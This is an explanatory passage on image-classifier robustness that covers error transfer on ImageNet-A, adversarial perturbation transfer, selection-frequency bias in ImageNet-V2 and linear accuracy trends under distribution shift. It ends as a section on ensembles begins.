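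Networks that weren't used to filter the photographs did almost as badly as the two that were. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% right, AlexNet 1.8%, VGG-16 2.6% and DenseNet-121 2.2%. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on ImageNet's own photographs of the same classes. Larger and newer designs trained on ImageNet did better, with 6.1% for ResNet-152, 22.4% for Res2Net-152 and 28.2% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer.

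### What filtering alone produces

Some transfer is inevitable, because any two competent classifiers share errors. Suppose that models A and B both have an error rate of m and that their error consistency is κ. They both miss a share m² + κm(1 − m) of the photographs. Dividing this by m, the share that A misses, gives B's error rate on A's failures:

$$\Pr(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses}) = m + \kappa(1-m)$$

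With m = 0.25 and κ = 0.6, typical values for ImageNet networks, B misses 70% of the photographs that A missed. Keeping only those that A missed would therefore lower B's accuracy from 75% to 30%, even if nobody looked for especially difficult photographs. A's accuracy would fall to zero, but only because the photographs were selected using its errors.

The new ResNet-50 missed 98% of ImageNet-A, far more than 70%. A strict filter can explain this, but only if the original pool contained photographs that ResNet-50s miss nearly every time. In the earlier example with a κ of 0.6, every run misses one group of photographs, and half of the runs miss each photograph in a second group. If the filter keeps only photographs that ten runs all missed, nearly all of those it keeps are from the first group, and a new run misses 99.9% of the photographs kept.

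In the other example with the same κ, every hard photograph has an error rate of 0.7, so a new run misclassifies 70% of the photographs that remain, however many runs are used to filter them. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has an average per-image error rate of about 0.98 on ImageNet-A, so ImageNet-A must be closer to the first example, and bad luck with the random seed explains almost none of these failures.

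### Why newer networks caught up so fast

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-A across a large collection of models. The relationship between the two accuracies changes sharply at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, where chance is 0.5% because there are 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet corresponds to at least eight on ImageNet-A.

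Filtering can produce such a bend without any special progress on hard photographs. Networks learn photographs in a similar order. If a stronger network correctly classifies every photograph that a weaker one does, then every network weaker than ResNet-50 fails on all the photographs that ResNet-50 misses. A stronger network with error rate m_B misses a share m_B/m_A of them, where m_A is ResNet-50's error rate. If m_A is about 10% on these 200 classes, each one-point drop in error on ordinary photographs lowers error on the filtered ones by about ten points. This is only a rough model, since ImageNet-A's photographs didn't come from ImageNet, but it gives about the right slope.

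The same thing happened with Swag, a filtered test of common sense for language models. The best model scored 59% when the test appeared, and BERT reached 86% two months later. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* concludes that filtering can create tests that are hard only for an existing class of models.

### How far the shared weakness has closed

The best models of 2025 and 2026 classified around 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The table compares a ResNet-50 with models from *Perception Encoder* (2025), *DINOv3* (2025) and *TuringViT* (2026). DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images, and a simple classifier trained on ImageNet was then added. The Perception Encoder and TuringViT models learned from images paired with text and classify zero-shot.

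| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | about 76% | 2.2% |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| TuringViT-24L | 83.9% | 89.7% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 85.4% | 92.6% |

The last two models do better on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet itself, partly because ImageNet-A leaves out most of the near-identical classes. The large Perception Encoder misclassifies only 7.4% of the ImageNet-A photographs, and some of those apparent errors are probably due to wrong labels.

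The comparison between ResNet-50 and SigLIP-B/16 best separates general difficulty from the weakness of one generation of models. Both get about 76% of ImageNet right, but ResNet-50 misses 98% of ImageNet-A and SigLIP-B/16 misses 55%. Since their ImageNet accuracy is about the same, the 43-point gap must come from some other difference between the models, such as their training data, objective or design. But 55% is more than twice SigLIP-B/16's error rate on ImageNet, so these photographs are also unusually hard for a model very different from ResNet-50.

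Ordinary error overlap could account for much of that remaining difficulty. ALIGN, another zero-shot model, is about as accurate as a ResNet-50 and has a κ of 0.37 with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With m = 0.25, the formula predicts that such a model would miss 53% of ResNet-50's failures, close to the 55%. The match may be partly coincidence, because ImageNet-A's filter was stricter than the formula assumes and its photographs came from other sources.

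More training data doesn't always help. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scenes, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, and it got only 1.6% of ImageNet-A right. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead raised accuracy to 11.4%. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A itself, it still got less than 2% of the rest right, so a few thousand similar examples can't easily fix the weakness.

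Models can also improve without new data. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) report that EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, got 38.1% right. AdvProp, a training method that adds perturbed photographs to the training set, raised this to 44.7%. SigLIP-B/16 scores about the same, although EfficientNet-B7 is much more accurate on ImageNet.

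The recent scores may slightly exaggerate the progress, because some models could have seen test photographs, or near copies of them, in training. Li and colleagues warn that large web collections may have similar origins to ImageNet-A, whose photographs also came from the web.

### Do backgrounds explain the failures?

Li and colleagues noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small and surrounded by clutter, or in unusual places, such as a stingray on the shore. They used a tool on 100 random photographs to highlight the regions that led to a network's prediction. In about 70% of the photographs that the network misclassified, those regions didn't overlap with the object.

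Ten volunteers cropped the photographs around the labeled object, as a test of whether the background causes the failures. They removed 127 photographs in which they saw objects from several classes or couldn't recognise the object even when they knew the label. Cropping raised accuracy considerably on the other 7,373.

| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% |
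| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

Li and colleagues also tested the public ResNet-50, whose score rose from 0% to 25.2%. The other networks' gains are fairer evidence, because ResNet-50 started at zero as a result of how the filter worked, and almost any change to the photographs could only have raised its score.

Cropping also enlarges the object in the network's input. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues removed the background but kept each object at about its original size. ResNet-50 then got 16.9% right, compared with 2.2% for a newly trained ResNet-50. About two thirds of the total gain seems to come from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object.

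*TuringViT* seems to support the idea that size matters. When an early version was trained on pictures of varying sizes instead of one fixed size, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 75.0% on ImageNet-A and from 64.8% to 77.3% on ImageNet. Errors fell by 42% and 36% respectively, so varying the sizes helped only slightly more on the hard photographs.

Failures caused by distracting backgrounds are still real failures. If many networks answer "volcano" because of the ground around a stingray, they share a weakness. The objection is stronger for photographs with several nameable objects, where the network may have correctly named an object other than the labeled one. The volunteers removed fewer than 2% of the photographs, including some because the object was unrecognisable, but they may have missed less obvious cases.

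Much of the difficulty also remains after cropping. Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus from 3,286 photographs. They left out very small objects, cropped each background until the object filled about as much of the picture as is usual in ImageNet, and discarded any photograph that ResNet-50 then recognised. EfficientNet-B7 classified 36.3% of the new set correctly, or 49.6% when trained with AdvProp.

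Two people who had trained on the classes got 79.5% and 76.7% right on a sample of 600 photographs. At least one of them was right on all but 47 (8%), so most of these photographs show enough to identify the object. But the comparison favours people, because Li and colleagues excluded two of their four volunteers for scoring below 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and because the second ResNet-50 filter made the set harder for networks in particular. The networks were more accurate on the photographs that both people recognised, so people and networks found some of the same photographs hard.

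### Why perturbations sometimes transfer

A perturbation computed from one model's gradients is tailored to that model's weights, so it is less obvious why it should also fool a model with different weights.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the models have learned the same fragile features. A feature here is any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label. Some of these patterns are so faint that people don't notice them, and a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. Networks learn to use them in training because they help to classify ordinary photographs. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn some of the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns will mislead both.

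Their main evidence came from training a new network on pictures whose labels nearly all looked wrong to a person. They slightly altered training pictures so that an existing network assigned them to another class, then labelled them as that class. The new network still did far better than chance on ordinary test pictures, so the slight changes must have carried real information about the classes. Architectures that learned more from such pictures were also easier to fool with perturbations computed from the existing network.

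Tramèr and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in 2017. A picture is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and a perturbation moves it a short way in some direction. Around a typical picture, many directions lead to a wrong answer. If two models share some of these directions, a perturbation along a shared one will fool both. The two explanations are compatible, since shared fragile features are one reason the models would share directions.

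Measured transfer of adversarial perturbations between models varies widely. A 2018 study by Su and colleagues, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, found that most perturbations crafted from one model transfer only within its family. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, report high transfer between three quite different convolutional networks, VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3. They trained a single small image filter that alters every photograph by the same rule, instead of calculating a separate perturbation for each one. On photographs from ImageNet-V2, the smallest filters changed 30% to 80% of predictions, depending on the network.

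Warnecke and Rieck attribute the transfer to the filter's small size. It contains only nine numbers, which leaves little room to fit the peculiarities of one model. Ordinary perturbations can change every pixel separately, so the result is limited as evidence about them. The quality limit Warnecke and Rieck give allows a typical pixel to change by up to a tenth of the full brightness range, so the filter may have more in common with digital damage such as blur or noise than with ordinary perturbations. Because all three networks were trained on ImageNet, the experiment can't show whether transfer depends on shared training data.

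### A shift that harms only one model

D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple model in which a change aimed at one network hardly affects another of the same design. The model is a network with one hidden layer:

$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx)$$

W is a matrix of fixed random weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts only θ. The network predicts a number instead of a class, so its error is the average squared difference from the correct number. D'Amour and colleagues studied the limit in which the number of training examples, the number of inputs and the width of the network all grow very large together.

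Two such networks with different random weights W have nearly the same error on ordinary test data. D'Amour and colleagues chose a small shift to increase the first network's error and added it to every test input. The first network's error roughly tripled while the second's barely changed, although both had the same design and training data.

When a network has more adjustable weights than training examples, many settings of those weights fit the examples perfectly. The random initial weights then help determine how the network responds to input changes in directions that the training data do not constrain. Each network is therefore vulnerable to shifts in different directions, and a shift that causes an error in one network is harmless to most others.

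This doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues. In the random-feature model, the inputs are random and the correct answer is a simple weighted sum of them, so the data contain no fragile but useful patterns, like those in photographs, for two networks to learn. The first layer also stays fixed, whereas training shapes every layer of a real image classifier and may push different networks towards the same weaknesses. The result proves that equal accuracy and identical training data don't guarantee transfer, but it doesn't predict how often perturbations transfer between real classifiers.

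### Comparing the two kinds of input

| | Hard photographs | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers find them | By searching many unmodified photographs | By calculating a small change to a chosen photograph |
| Information needed | The model's answers, and for ImageNet-A its confidence | The model's gradients, or estimates of them from many queries |
| Transfer to a new random seed | Missed 98% of the time on ImageNet-A | Almost none in the random-feature model |
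| Transfer to other architectures | Very high up to ResNet-50's accuracy, lower beyond it | Mostly within a family in one study, high across three networks in another |
| Effect of different training data | Large for models trained on web pictures with text | Should matter if shared features cause transfer |

The first two rows help explain the others. Hard photographs show things that occur in the world, and many are hard for reasons that affect other models too, such as small objects or misleading backgrounds. Perturbations are calculated from a model's gradients, which can produce images that no camera would, including ones that exploit an accident of a single training run. It is therefore more surprising when a perturbation transfers to another model than when a photograph does.

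Resistance to one kind of input also doesn't reliably bring resistance to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained to withstand perturbations, and it got only 1.7% of ImageNet-A right, slightly less than the ordinary ResNet-50. AdvProp, which also trains on perturbed photographs, did help EfficientNet-B7. For ImageNet-V2, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* reports a correlation of −0.05, practically zero, between a model's resistance to perturbations and how far its accuracy exceeds what its ImageNet score predicts.

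It is less clear whether the fooled models give the same wrong label. Hendrycks and colleagues report only accuracies for the networks they tested on ImageNet-A, so two networks that each fail on 98% of the photographs could be making the same mistakes or different ones. They also capped each confusion at 15 photographs, which made the filter networks' mistakes more varied than they would naturally be. Warnecke and Rieck's success rate counts any change of prediction, so it doesn't show whether two networks changed to the same answer either. If shared features cause the transfer, the wrong labels should often match, because the same false evidence would lead both models to the same class.

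None of the experiments described here tests both kinds of input under matched conditions. Such a test would use one source model and several target models of similar accuracy, each trained with several seeds. Researchers would give the targets the photographs that the source misses, along with perturbed copies of photographs that every model gets right. They would record the wrong labels as well as the error rates, and repeat the experiment with targets trained on other data. The formula m + κ(1 − m) would give the expected transfer for the hard photographs but not for the perturbed ones, because κ measures how two models' errors overlap on unmodified photographs, not which directions of perturbation both are vulnerable to.

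## Why accuracy falls by similar amounts on replicated ImageNet test sets

ImageNet-A is hard because its creators used classifiers to choose the photographs. People alone chose the photographs in ImageNet-V2, yet every model tested was less accurate on them than on the original validation photographs, and accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points for nearly all the models.

### Rebuilding two test sets

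Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords. They looked up which keywords the CIFAR-10 pictures came from and drew new pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions. One researcher took the role of the original student annotators, and another reviewed the choices. Removing near copies of existing CIFAR-10 pictures left a set of about 2,000.

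For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 photographs with the definition of a class and selected the photographs that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each photograph. The researchers then sampled ten photographs per class and removed any wrong labels they noticed.

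Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some examples, including random features and Fisher vectors, which are older methods that don't use deep networks.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| WideResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
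| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

The models kept almost the same order. On ImageNet, PNASNet slipped from first place to third, while ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet 64th. A straight line fits the accuracies well:

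$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%, \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

Sampling error can't explain the drops, because with 10,000 photographs it would rarely change accuracy by more than one percentage point.

### Why overfitting would look different

Researchers had compared models on the same two test sets for almost a decade, so they may have gradually tuned their models to those particular pictures. The drop in accuracy would then be the amount by which this tuning had inflated the old scores.

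PNASNet beats AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet photographs and by 28.2 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues argue that overfitting to the old photographs would produce a different pattern. Later models come after more rounds of tuning, so they should have gained more on the old photographs than on the new ones. A line plotting new accuracy against old accuracy would then have a slope below one, and in an extreme case accuracy on the new set would stop rising.

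The argument rules out overfitting that grows with each generation of models but, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, not a loss of accuracy that is the same for all of them. They also considered the possibility that similarity between models limits overfitting. Mania and colleagues later developed this idea into a limit on the harm from reusing a test set.

If tuning isn't the cause, the new pictures must be harder, but on CIFAR-10 it was difficult to find out how. A network trained to tell old pictures from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Adding half of the new pictures to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to only 85.1% or 85.4%, depending on the split. Nine graduate students classified the pictures that most models missed, roughly the hardest 5% of each set. They averaged 0.8 points higher on the new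 pictures, so those were no harder for people than the old ones.

### How obvious the object is

A likely cause of the accuracy drop on ImageNet is the images' selection frequency, the share of workers who select an image as an example of its class. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of photographs, using a different selection-frequency rule to choose the images for each.

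| Photographs chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |
| Ten with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten matched to the original validation photographs | 0.73 | −11.8 points |

The choice of rule moves the average score by about 14 points, roughly the full range of accuracy among the ImageNet networks Recht and colleagues tested that did better than AlexNet. Researchers normally call the matched version ImageNet-V2. To build it, Recht and colleagues mixed original validation photographs into the workers' grids and measured how often those were selected too. They then sampled new photographs so that each class had the same spread of selection frequencies as in the original validation set.

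The original photographs averaged 0.71, slightly less than the new ones. By this measure the new set should have been a little easier, so the 12-point drop in accuracy was puzzling.

### How matching on a noisy measurement goes wrong

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would accept a photograph. Some photographs look clearer than they are because the ten happened to be generous, and this happens more often in a pool with many unclear photographs.

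Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph, clear and unclear. On average, 90% of workers accept a clear one and 60% accept an unclear one. Clear photographs make up 80% of the old test set but 30% of the new pool, because nobody has filtered the pool yet. Ten workers judge every photograph.

A clear photograph is accepted by exactly eight of the ten workers 19.4% of the time, and an unclear one 12.1% of the time. Among photographs with eight votes, 86% are clear in the old set, where most photographs are clear to begin with, but only 41% are clear in the pool. Both groups have a measured selection frequency of 0.8, but if many more workers judged them, the acceptance rate would be 86% for the old photographs and 72% for the new ones.

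If the researchers match the two sets at every number of votes, 61% of the photographs in the new set are clear instead of 80%. A classifier that gets 85% of clear photographs and 45% of unclear ones right would then fall from 77% to 69%. Other classifiers with a similar gap in accuracy between clear and unclear photographs would lose about as much. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one.

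Rechecking the same votes can't reveal the error, because the researchers chose the new photographs to make those votes match. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each of many fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look biased, but flipping them again would show that they are fair.

More workers reduce the bias but don't remove it. In a simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, the true selection frequencies in the pool follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and those in the old set follow Beta(α + 1, β), which leans towards higher values. With n workers per photograph, the matched set is a mixture of the two:

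$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}(s)$$

If α and β are both 2, using ten workers gives a set that is 71% like the old one and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With forty workers, the set is 91% like the old one.

### How much of the drop remains

Engstrom and colleagues put old and new photographs into the same grids and collected 40 fresh judgments for each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, which reverses the earlier order, as the theory predicts. Both figures are higher than before, probably because this study paid better and accepted only workers with a good record.

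The bias also shows up in the original votes, so the change of workers isn't the whole explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. Votes they held back from the matching also gave a selection frequency 2 to 3 points lower than the votes they used.

They then estimated how models would score if the new set had the same true selection frequencies as the old one. Reweighting the new photographs using the 40 judgments reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because even 40 judgments are noisy. The jackknife, a standard correction that measures how the result changes when one worker is left out, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Finally, they fitted curves for the true selection frequencies and for how accuracy depends on them, which left 3.6 ± 1.5 points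 unexplained.

The last figure assumes that the fitted curves have the right shape, and the margin of 1.5 doesn't include errors from a wrong shape. By all three methods, at least half of the drop comes from the difference in selection frequency. Some of the rest may too, because Engstrom and colleagues didn't model some workers accepting more photographs than others. The old photographs have also passed two rounds of judging, years apart, while the new ones have passed only one.

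The correction also lowers the slope, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Newer models now gain about as much on the new photographs as on the old, rather than more, so there is still no sign of growing overfitting. A constant penalty of up to a few points would fit these results.

The models are worse at recognising less obvious objects, and ImageNet-V2 contains more of these than its creators intended. The corrected figure therefore doesn't mean that only the test was at fault. Most of the new photographs still show what their labels say, and most workers accept them.

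Later work suggests that label errors also contribute to the drop in accuracy. Guo's 66 classifiers all fail on the same 7.3% of ImageNet-V2, compared with 3.8% of the original validation set, and mislabeled photographs seem to account for about 2.6 of the extra 3.5 percentage points. The comparison is rough because different people checked the two sets. Mislabeled photographs may cause more shared failures on ImageNet-V2 because networks learn the original annotators' mistakes from the training set, while the new workers made different mistakes. The effect of label errors probably overlaps with the selection-frequency effect instead of adding to it, since workers tend to reject wrong labels.

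### Why the accuracies fall on a line

Harder photographs explain why scores fall, but not why the accuracies of so many different models stay close to one line. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra derive the line from the overlap of the models' errors. They use the dominance probability, the share of photographs that the weaker of two models gets right and the stronger gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. It was smaller for pairs with a larger accuracy gap.

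Imagine three models that are right on 600, 700 and 800 of 1,000 photographs, with a dominance probability of zero. Each model then gets everything right that a weaker one does, and the photographs fall into four groups:

| Who is right | Old set | Uniform drop | Slope of 1.11 | No line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 600 | 490 | 470 | 500 |
| Only the two stronger models | 100 | 100 | 111 | 400 |
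| Only the strongest | 100 | 100 | 111 | 0 |
| None | 200 | 310 | 308 | 100 |
| **Accuracies** | 60, 70, 80% | 49, 59, 69% | 47, 58, 69% | 50, 90, 90% |

If the new set differs only in having more photographs that all three models miss and fewer that all three get right, every model loses the same number of percentage points. If the two groups of photographs that only some of the models get right also grow by 11%, the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy becomes 1.11 and the stronger models lose slightly less, much as on ImageNet-V2.

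The last column shows why overlapping errors alone don't guarantee a line. The models' errors are still perfectly nested, but the new set has many more photographs that only the weakest model gets wrong, and none that the middle model gets wrong and the strongest gets right. The middle model therefore ends up 20 points above the line through the other two.

Mania and Sra therefore add an assumption about the shift. For any three models, take each combination of right and wrong answers on which they don't all agree, and let p be its share of the old set and q its share of the new one. These shares must stay reasonably close:

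$$(1-\delta_1)\,p - \nu_1 \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1+\delta_2)\,p + \nu_2$$

Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, every combination satisfies this with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. Apart from a small allowance, no group shrinks by more than 31% or grows by more than 38%. For nested models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, these bounds keep the middle one within 5.5 points of the line through the other two.

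This second assumption is also not enough on its own. If the same three models make independent errors, a shift within these limits can change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which makes the middle model the worst and puts it 16 points off the line. Real models' errors are neither independent nor perfectly nested. With dominance probabilities of up to 5%, the middle model could be 8.4 points off the line through the other two, though a better-placed line would be within 4.2 points of all three.

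That is enough to explain a rough trend, but the actual trend is tighter than the theory requires. Mania and Sra also don't explain why the models' errors are nested. They point out that CLIP was the only model at the time to do better on ImageNet-V2 than expected from its ImageNet accuracy, and guess that its errors are less similar to those of the other models. The low error consistency between CLIP and a ResNet-50 fits that guess.

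### The probit scale

A straight line in percentages can't hold everywhere, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. Recht and colleagues' formula gives about 19% for the Fisher vectors in the table, but they scored 24%. The fit is better on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Using this scale on ImageNet-V2 reduces the line's largest error from 4.4 points to 1.0.

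The slope also depends on the scale. PNASNet leads AlexNet by 0.79 units on the old ImageNet photographs and 0.74 on the new ones, so the slope between them is slightly below one. The best CIFAR-10 model in the table leads the worst by 1.08 units on both sets, a slope of about one. The best CIFAR-10 models therefore have smaller drops largely because their accuracy is close to 100%. PyramidNet lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

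Recht and colleagues show that a simple model, much like the one from item response theory, produces a line on this scale. A classifier with skill s is right on a photograph of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ reverses the probit conversion. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

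A new test set changes the mean μ and spread σ of image difficulty equally for all classifiers, so their probit accuracies on the new set are a linear function of those on the original. If accuracy falls and the slope is close to one, the new photographs are harder on average but about equally varied in difficulty.

### A line without shared difficulty

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar linear trends on other kinds of test sets as well as replicated ones. Among 219 models, ImageNet accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance in ImageNet-V2 accuracy on the probit scale. For satellite images, accuracy on earlier years explained 98.4% of the variance in accuracy on later years, on the same scale. Training longer, using more data of the same kind or switching to nearest neighbours, a much simpler method, typically moved a model along the line.

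Their theoretical explanation treats an image as a point x in a space with d dimensions. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the points of each class form a round cloud with spread σ around the centre yμ. A linear classifier picks a direction θ of length one and predicts the class from the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift replaces the centre μ by αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread σ by γσ. The new accuracy, on the probit scale, is

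$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so θ·Δ is close to zero. Its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. All classifiers therefore lie near a line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an accuracy of 84% falls to 76%, and 98% falls to 92%.

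Miller and colleagues use the same model to show when the trend should fail. If an opponent who knows the classifiers chooses Δ, the last term is no longer small. That term may also matter if a classifier was trained on other data that contain information about the shift. The trend also breaks if the clouds aren't round and the shift changes their shape.

They tested the last prediction on CIFAR-10. When they added noise that was independent at every pixel, old accuracy explained only 44% of the variance in new accuracy. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 pictures, old accuracy explained 93%. This supports the prediction, though real networks are far from linear and real pictures don't form two round clouds.

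### When better models do worse

The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

On some datasets, higher accuracy on familiar images goes with lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. This can happen when models rely on a shortcut, such as identifying nails by the wood around them, that misleads them on the new images. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report such inverse trends on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. For Camelyon17, they took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained the last layer of each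 for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on images from familiar hospitals did slightly worse on images from the new one.

Accuracies on familiar hospitals spanned a narrow range, and some of the inverse trends are visible only in enlarged plots. The trends became obvious when Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the pattern by comparing too narrow a selection of models. When they plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the versions trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band and the inverse trends were no longer visible.

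*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the usual positive relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets. In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted its label, but less reliably in the new test set. Among models that fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on the original test set went with lower accuracy on the new one. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had memorised the errors. Misleading cues can also make the relationship curved without reversing it throughout, as in the moon-shaped pattern described in *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023).

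Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a test set would expose models' reliance on misleading cues. They show that when these conditions hold, the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets disappears. Most of the popular test sets they examined still show this relationship, so they conclude that those sets are poorly suited to finding such cues. On that reading, the linear relationship on ImageNet-V2 reflects a mild shift and is weak evidence of how the same models would cope with a severe one.

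Newer tests still show milder trends. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger models were more accurate on shifted images, but their higher accuracy on standard images explained the improvement.

### What a uniform drop hides

Equal drops in accuracy, like equal accuracies, don't show whether two models miss the same photographs. They also can't show that any particular photograph became harder, because the old and new test sets contain different photographs.

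Even a perfect line across many models doesn't imply that their errors overlap. In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, two classifiers with perpendicular directions θ can have the same accuracy before and after the shift. Because each class is spread equally in all directions, the two classifiers' errors are unrelated within each class, so their error consistency is zero. Mania and Sra's theory shows that overlapping errors can produce a line, but it doesn't show that they are necessary for one.

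The evidence for overlap on ImageNet therefore has to come from comparing models' answers photograph by photograph. This also shows differences that don't appear in overall accuracy. If two equally accurate models have a dominance probability of 5%, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the photographs, or 5,000 of the 50,000 in the validation set.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which test images each of hundreds or thousands of models got right, then used a program to select images on which the generally better models did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on unfamiliar ones was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location,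 it was 0.89 over all 6,122 images and −0.77 on a selected 1,000.

The size of these groups is less striking than it seems, because images on which the models agree make a group larger without affecting which model scores higher. For example, if only the stronger model is right on 1,500 of 10,000 images and only the weaker model is right on 500, they are both right or both wrong on the other 8,000. The weaker model then scores higher on the 85% of the test set that remains after removing the 1,500.

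Reversing the trend across hundreds of models is harder, and Salaudeen and colleagues tested the selected images on models that were not used to select them. The reversal therefore reflects consistent differences in which images weaker and stronger models get right. Accuracy on the most frequently missed images had almost no correlation with accuracy on familiar data, so simply collecting the hardest images would not have produced the reversal. In the X-ray group, the models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, which the average over all patients had hidden.

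## What ensembles gain from models that fail differently

When two equally accurate classifiers fail on different photographs, each could correct some of the other's mistakes. An ensemble takes advantage of this by combining the outputs of several models into one prediction.

### A vote among three models

Suppose three classifiers are each right on 800 of 1,000 photographs. A majority vote is right on a photograph when at least two of them are. An ideal selector, which picks a correct classifier whenever there is one, would reach the upper limit that Nagao and Machida call coverage. Such a selector would require the correct labels in advance, so nobody can build one.

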